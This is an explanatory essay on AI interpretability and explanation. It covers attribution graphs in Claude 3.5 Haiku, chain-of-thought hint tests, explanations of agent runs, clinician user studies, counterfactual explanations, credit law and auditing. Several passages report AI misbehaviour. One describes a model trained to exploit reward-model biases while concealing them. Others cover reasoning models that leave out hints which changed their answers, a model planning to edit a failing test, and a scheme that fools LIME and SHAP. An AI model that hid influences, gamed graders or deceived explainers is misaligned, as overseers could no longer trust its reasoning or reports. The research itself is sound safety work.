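*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares a model's rationale for one small sum with its internal computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the usual school method. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

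The researchers' trace of the computation shows two parallel paths instead. One path works with rough sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The rationale was partly right, since the network did look up 6 + 9, but the trace contains no carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanations need not match what the network does.

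One arithmetic example doesn't show how often rationales are wrong, and the obvious account is sometimes largely correct. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same model answered "Austin", and the trace shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The trace also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which an explanation that mentioned only the Texas step would leave out.

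Training can also make a model's rationale misleading. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its replies, such as a supposed preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. Training had penalised any mention of these biases, so asking the model about its aims did not reveal them. The team found internal units related to the biases, and suppressing these units cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But the team already knew about the biases, and an auditor who didn't would have a harder task.

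### Building an attribution graph

The trace is called an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to make one in *Circuit Tracing*. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so knowing which units were active explains little. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with new units, 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A penalty in training keeps nearly all of these units at zero for any one token. Anthropic calls the new units "features", though they are not input variables. People name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

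To explain one output, the researchers then take five steps:

1. They substitute the new units for the feed-forward blocks and add a correction wherever the imitation is inexact, so that the output stays the same.
2. They hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for this prompt, much as some versions of LRP do. The input to each new unit is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones.
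3. They draw an arrow for each contribution, which equals the earlier unit's activation times the weight of the connection. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.
4. They remove the units and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar units by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing activity in the original. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

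The answer of 98 doesn't show whether the network carries a 1, because 9 + 9 would also require carrying. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit path, the units for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active, which is better evidence against carrying. The network evidently estimates the size of the sum without first working out the last digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition differently. They found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. Ameisen and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their own account, since a position on a helix can encode both a number's rough size and its last digit, but some of their units don't fit the helix description. Even a careful account of a model's internals therefore depends partly on which units the researchers choose.

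### What the graph leaves out

The graph can't explain the attention weights because they are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model chose option B because units marked B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which happened in the attention layers.

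The corrections are also unexplained. When the researchers entered a request for malware in scrambled letters, the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graph also shows only active units, but a unit can matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" units are active by default, and units for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about a name it only half recognises, the important event may be that the "can't answer" units were suppressed, which an ordinary graph doesn't show.

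Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the graphs cover a small fraction of the model's computation. Researchers can use attribution graphs to show that a particular rationale is wrong, but they can't yet use them to check whichever answer a user asks about.

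### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Written reasoning can present the steps in a different order from the one the network used. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied this by 5. Lindsey and colleagues' graph indicates that the network got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new number.

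Researchers can test for such influences without tracing the network. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they labelled answers with a positional pattern or attributed an answer to an authority, and models changed their answers without mentioning either influence.

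In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate completeness. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned exploiting them less than 2% of the time.

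Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that gave the user's opinion and 35.5% for "consistency" hints.

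These rates also depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Young reports that three automatic methods of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A ten-point gap between models in different studies may therefore come only from differences in judging, but the gap between 40% and 90% in a single study is much harder to explain that way.

Users who see only the final answer learn less. The companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer.

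| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Young interprets a similar gap in his own data as models suppressing what they had recognised. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so suppression may not be needed to explain the omission. A keyword search also can't distinguish admitting that a hint influenced the answer from merely mentioning the hint. For example, a model may write that a professor prefers C and then claim to have reached C independently.

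### Incomplete but useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A few paragraphs can't list everything that influenced a large network, and leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest false. The hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning from three fairly small models as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning had affected the answer.

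They also found that the more times a model writes its reasoning, the more likely at least one version is to mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 versions. They take this to mean that the other versions were merely incomplete. But the chance would rise even if mentions were random. If each version independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 versions would have an 81% chance of including at least one mention, but someone who saw only one version would still have just a 10% chance of seeing it.

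Their best evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect from its effect through the written reasoning. They take the reasoning a model wrote when given the hint, attach it to the question without the hint, and measure how likely the model is to give the hinted answer. Here is an invented example.

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
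| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 40% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the effect through the reasoning is 30. For the professor hint, the real effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's program for detecting mentions was often wrong, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated some of their other tests using only cases without any hint words.

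This is good evidence that written reasoning often helps produce the answer, but not that it correctly states where its steps came from. In the cosine problem, writing 0.8 probably led the model to answer 4, but the text left out that 0.8 came from the user's suggestion.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't exactly match the internal computation. If a model writes that it will edit a failing test instead of fixing the program, a reviewer can stop it without knowing what else influenced it. Reasoning that contains no such statement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, varies sharply between model families. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had decreased for GPT-6 Astra.

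### Explaining a sequence of actions

An agent is a system in which a language model acts in steps, for instance by searching a database, reading the result and changing a booking. Attribution methods can score the inputs to any one action, but those inputs may come from earlier actions. Suppose an airline's agent misreads the fare rules at step 2, writes "not refundable" in its notes and refuses a refund at step 9. An attribution for the refusal may correctly score the note highest, but the developer needs to find the mistake at step 2.

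Long written reasoning poses the same problem, since each sentence becomes input for the next. Walker and Ewetz designed their tracing method for this case. It scores how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier one, keeps only the positive scores and scales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

Suppose an answer depends 80% on an intermediate sentence and 20% on sentence A of the prompt, and the intermediate sentence depends 90% on sentence B of the prompt and 10% on A. B's share of the influence on the answer is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and A's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A method that counted only direct influence would give B a share of zero. Walker and Ewetz also call their diagram an attribution graph, but it connects pieces of text rather than units inside the network. It can't show how a database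 request led to the result, because that happens outside the model.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose explaining an agent's behaviour from the record of the whole run. They tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each record without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of fault. Losing track of the state of the task, for instance by relying on outdated details, was the fault most strongly associated with failure. Agents with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for agents without it.

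Chaduvula and colleagues say that the fault reduces the chance of success by 49%, but they show only an association, since harder tasks could cause both the fault and the failure. They also studied only 50 runs. Their percentages imply that the fault occurred in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although another of their tables lists 22 failures and 28 successes. A difference as large as the one implied by their percentages would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and they made six comparisons. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so a fault flagged in a failed run may not be what made it fail.

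They also trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and calculated Shapley values for it. These values ranked the faults by importance across all the runs, but couldn't show where a particular run went wrong. They therefore recommend giving people an account of the run, the records that support it and the results of checks, such as replaying the run. In the refund example, a developer could correct the note at step 2 and run the agent again from there. Because an agent may act differently each time, the developer would need several runs with the correction and several without it to tell whether the note caused the refusal.

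## Whether explanations serve users, affected people and auditors

A developer who suspects that a wrong note led an agent to refuse a refund can test this by correcting the note and running the agent again. Doctors and borrowers who were refused loans can't run the model, and often auditors can't either, so they depend on the explanation. They also need different things from it, so an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another.

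### Whether people understand correct explanations

Researchers who make explanations more faithful usually assume that users will then understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this on 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label jagged curves A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of each curve, which contained a peak for A or a valley for B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made this stretch hard to find. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve but didn't show which label it supported. For some groups, the researchers moved the marked region sideways so it only partly covered the stretch that determined the label. Everyone practised on 20 curves with the AI's answer revealed, then predicted 20 more without it.

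| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the heatmaps with 70% and 55% overlap were almost worthless. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. An improvement in faithfulness may therefore matter a lot to users or hardly at all, depending on where it falls on this scale.

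Even heatmaps with 100% overlap helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule, and nine described a wrong one. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap.

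The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so participants never had to decide whether to reject its answer.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

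The true share is probably higher, because the team didn't read the other 18,001 papers, and a paper can include a user study without using those words in its abstract. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which the team cites, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had tested with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, 93% of papers would still have no such test.

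Thirteen of the 128 tests didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants wrongly thought they understood the AI, so answers to that question are weak evidence of whether a method works.

### Doctors with a biased model

Users can follow a model's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Explanations are supposed to reduce both mistakes by showing when the model's reasons are bad.

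Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. For three of these, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of what the model had relied on in the X-ray.

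| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, so the trial isn't good evidence that they reduced it.

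The heatmaps did show evidence of bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose low density is a sign of age. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was outside the lungs, infer that the model was unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it. The researchers who found the source tag on horse pictures were looking for faults and could compare many heatmaps, whereas each clinician was trying to diagnose a patient and saw three biased cases. US regulators have nevertheless asked developers to make their models' logic reviewable so that clinicians can catch such errors.

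The participants worked from written cases and couldn't examine the patient or order another test, either of which might have helped them spot some of the wrong advice. But clinicians on a busy ward may have less time to study a heatmap.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the heatmaps always came last.

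### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), 340 people were asked to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

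In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, the path made no clear difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort involved. Solving a large maze takes a long time, so people are tempted to accept the suggestion, but they can quickly follow a drawn path until it hits a wall. In a small maze, people can check the answer without help.

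This probably also explains why the heatmaps helped the clinicians so little. A maze path lets people check the answer, because any path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is a solution, however the AI found it. A heatmap over the lungs shows where the model found its evidence, but the lungs are the right place to look whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Explanations that make an answer easy to check, such as a quotation from the document it came from, should therefore reduce over-reliance more than explanations that only describe the model. Few medical or financial predictions can be checked this easily. For example, nobody can check today whether a borrower will repay in five years.

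An average can also improve without people getting better at spotting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement must have come mainly from participants following right advice more often.

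Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people follow 70% of the right advice and override 40% of the wrong advice, so they respond appropriately 56 + 8 = 64 times. If explanations make them follow 75% of the right advice and override only 35% of the wrong advice, the total rises to 60 + 7 = 67. The explanations have made people more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. This raises the total because the AI is usually right, but would lower it if the AI were wrong in more than half of the cases.

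### What the pooled studies show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given both AI predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that gain comes from the predictions, since people given both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

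Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

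Haag left out studies that showed explanations only after each task to help people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that most of this research has overlooked learning. They re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together against whichever of the two did better alone. In a typical study, participants completed about 30 tasks in one session without finding out which answers were right.

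When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by 0.30. That second estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero. Feedback could plausibly help, since a user who learns how each case turned out can discover what a bad explanation looks like. But no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited people better. Feedback is also slowest where the stakes are high. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

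### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan is affected by the model's output but doesn't decide whether to follow it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people in this position, such as "If your income had been €7,000 higher, you would have got the loan." The borrower can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the higher income.

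To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real data, y′ is the score needed for approval, and d measures how much the data have changed. The first term pulls the score towards the target, and the second keeps the changes small. The program raises λ until the score is close enough. For d, Wachter and her co-authors add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's typical spread in the data. This favours changes to only a few features.

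Suppose one unit of income is €10,000 a year, one unit of savings is €6,000, and Clara's score is 1 point too low under both the income-heavy and the savings-heavy loan models.

| Change | Total change in units | Points gained, income-heavy model | Points gained, savings-heavy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,700 more income | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| €12,000 more savings | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| €5,000 more income and €3,000 more savings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

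If the lender uses the income-heavy model, each of the three changes would get Clara the loan, so all three are true counterfactual explanations. The search reports the first because it is the smallest change. But Clara may have no chance of a pay rise, yet be able to save €12,000 over a few years. The distance formula doesn't include which changes are feasible for her unless somebody adds that information.

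The choice also lets the lender give a true counterfactual explanation while hiding the reason an applicant would most want to contest. If its model also uses applicants' postcodes, the lender can truthfully tell Clara about her income and never mention that a different postcode would have been enough.

If the lender replaces its model with the savings-heavy one before Clara reapplies, the pay rise gets her only a third of the points she needs. The combined change works under both models because both treat income and savings taken together the same way.

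### Changing the score and changing the risk

Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change a person can make to reverse a decision. A true counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee recourse. If Clara gets her €6,700 by changing employer, her time in her current job falls to zero, and a model that deducts a point for this would refuse her again.

An applicant can also raise a score without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose 90% of borrowers with a landline repay their loans, compared with 70% of those without one, because people with landlines have usually lived in one place for years. A lender approves only people with landlines. It can truthfully tell a refused applicant, "With a landline, you would have got the loan." The applicant can install one within weeks, but it won't help them repay. If half of all applicants have no landline and they all install one, the lender approves everybody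 and 80% repay instead of 90%. Three in ten of the new borrowers default, which harms them as well as the lender.

An applicant can also become a safer borrower without their credit score changing, for example when their employer makes a temporary job permanent but the application form doesn't ask about contracts. No explanation of the model can show a lender which changes would make people more likely to repay, just as a suppressor variable's high importance score doesn't make it worth treating.

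The popularity of counterfactual explanations also doesn't show that they are useful. In another study from the medical imaging review, 118 people without medical training did better on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual images than with LIME or LRP heatmaps. However, Haag's pooled estimate provides no evidence that counterfactuals make people's decisions more accurate.

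### What European law requires

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case much like Clara's. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court held that this is a real right to an explanation, settling much of the earlier doubt about whether the regulation contains one. Under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency Schufa, calculating a score can itself count as a fully automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

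The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Publishing the model isn't enough, because a complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

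A list attributing 40% of a refusal to income would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show how a different income would have affected the decision. Readers can work that out from the weights of a linear model, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the Shapley values of a neural network don't determine it. If the list comes from a surrogate model, it also describes a model that the company didn't apply to anybody. Counterfactual explanations match the court's suggestion better, though a single one reveals little about the procedure.

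The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any information it can provide to explain its output. Attribution lists could be part of this, but a bank also needs error rates, which they don't contain.

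Under Article 86, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right reaches further than the data protection rule because it covers decisions in which a human had the last word. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An accurate attribution list could supply some of the main elements, but it couldn't show Clara whether a bank employee reviewed her score or had the power to overrule it.

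These duties start later than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 is among the postponed duties. It is less clear where Article 86 stands. It belongs to a different chapter, which the original Act brought into force in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter. Applicants may therefore find Article 86 hard to use before December 2027.

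### What American law requires

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required US lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official interpretation of the regulation suggests giving no more than four reasons. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

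This is close to requiring an attribution list, and an accurate list of the features that lowered the score most would probably comply. The word "principal" is difficult to apply because the official interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60.

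| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The applicant lost most on income (8 points short) compared with people who narrowly passed, but most on debts (10 points short) compared with everybody. The two methods use different baselines, and the law allows either answer. The points on a scorecard aren't in dispute, but a lender with a neural network has to choose an attribution method as well as a baseline, and the top reason may change whenever it retrains the model.

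Accurate reasons for a decision may not help the person who receives them. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by automated decisions mostly want something done about those decisions, and that a right to an explanation leaves individuals to find the faults. They suggested that outside auditors who test a system could do more.

### What an auditor can conclude from explanations

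An auditor has to draw conclusions about decisions that nobody has examined. Suppose an auditor picks 300 refusals at random from 100,000, studies an explanation of each and finds no sign of discrimination. If 1% of all refusals were discriminatory, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The auditor can therefore be reasonably confident that the total is not much more than 1,000, but cannot rule out several hundred. If the explanations expose discrimination only half the time, the limit doubles to about 2,000. If the lender picks the 300 cases, the auditor cannot infer any limit from them.

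The sample may not include the cases that safety reviewers need to examine. A language model might behave dangerously only after an unusual request or when it has access to certain tools. Explanations of 300 ordinary conversations would describe only what the model did in those conversations, and a random sample of past use can't include conditions that have not yet occurred.

An auditor can draw stronger conclusions from a readable model. The three-rule model for predicting arrests uses only age, sex and prior offences, so an auditor who reads it knows that changing anyone's recorded race can't change their prediction. The auditor still needs data to find out whether prior offences act as a proxy for race.

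### Explanations made to deceive

A dishonest owner can also design a model to produce innocent explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite work by Slack and colleagues from 2020 that did this to LIME and SHAP. The deception works because many of the altered copies that these methods use are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. It has two parts:

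1. The lender trains a small classifier to tell real applications from altered copies.
2. If an application looks real, the system refuses women. If it looks altered, the system decides by something harmless, such as the length of the loan.

The explanation method mostly samples the model's harmless behaviour, so it reports that the length of the loan mattered and sex hardly did, but the model still applies the discriminatory rule to every real woman who requests a loan.

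Explaining the system with a surrogate model allows a simpler trick called fairwashing. Many simple models may imitate a lender's system about equally well, and the lender can publish whichever looks fairest.

Popoola and Sheppard reach the sweeping conclusion that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a decision process is fair. They call a process fair if people with the same relevant features get the same explanations whatever their group. They imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved, though the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Comparing approval rates would miss this. They argue that nobody can tell from observed decisions how the model would have treated a person from another group unless they make assumptions about causes.

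The argument is sound for questions about the real world, since belonging to another group might also have changed a person's income or education. It proves less about whether the recorded sex directly affects a particular decision. An auditor who can run the model can test this without a theory of causes by entering the same application twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing the outputs. Because both applications look real, the lender's trick is also much less likely to work. The auditor can also use the lender's real decisions to compare how often it refused men and women with similar finances.

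### One kind of evidence

Even if direct tests are more reliable, explanations can help auditors decide what to test. An image classifier might wrongly depend on thousands of things, and nobody thought of pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari until a heatmap had highlighted the tag. An explanation can also reveal a bad reason behind a correct output, which comparing error rates may never do. If a language model wrote out a plan to cheat, or an internal unit linked to deception were active, a reviewer would know where to look next.

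The case against relying on explanations starts with those that don't look suspicious. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. The model's explanations look suspicious 40% of the time if it has the fault and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| What the explanations look like | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| Before looking | 20% |
| Suspicious | 50% |
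| Clean | 14% |

A suspicious explanation is worth following up, although half of such leads will be false. An explanation that shows nothing suspicious barely changes the auditor's opinion. These figures are invented, but Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted artefacts suggest that 40% would be optimistic for a fault nobody was looking for. One confirmed fault is enough to refute a claim that a model ignores sex or age, but the claim remains unproven even if many explanations show no fault.

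Clean explanations can also do harm if a regulator accepts them instead of tests, or if they make the people supervising a system less watchful. Many clinicians in the *JAMA* trial followed the model even though their heatmaps showed its fault.

All of this assumes that the model's owner is honest. If the owner can produce a clean explanation whatever the model does, seeing one leaves the chance of a fault at 20%. An auditor who may only read what the owner sends can't tell whether the explanation is honest, so permission to choose the cases and run the model is more useful than any explanation the owner supplies.
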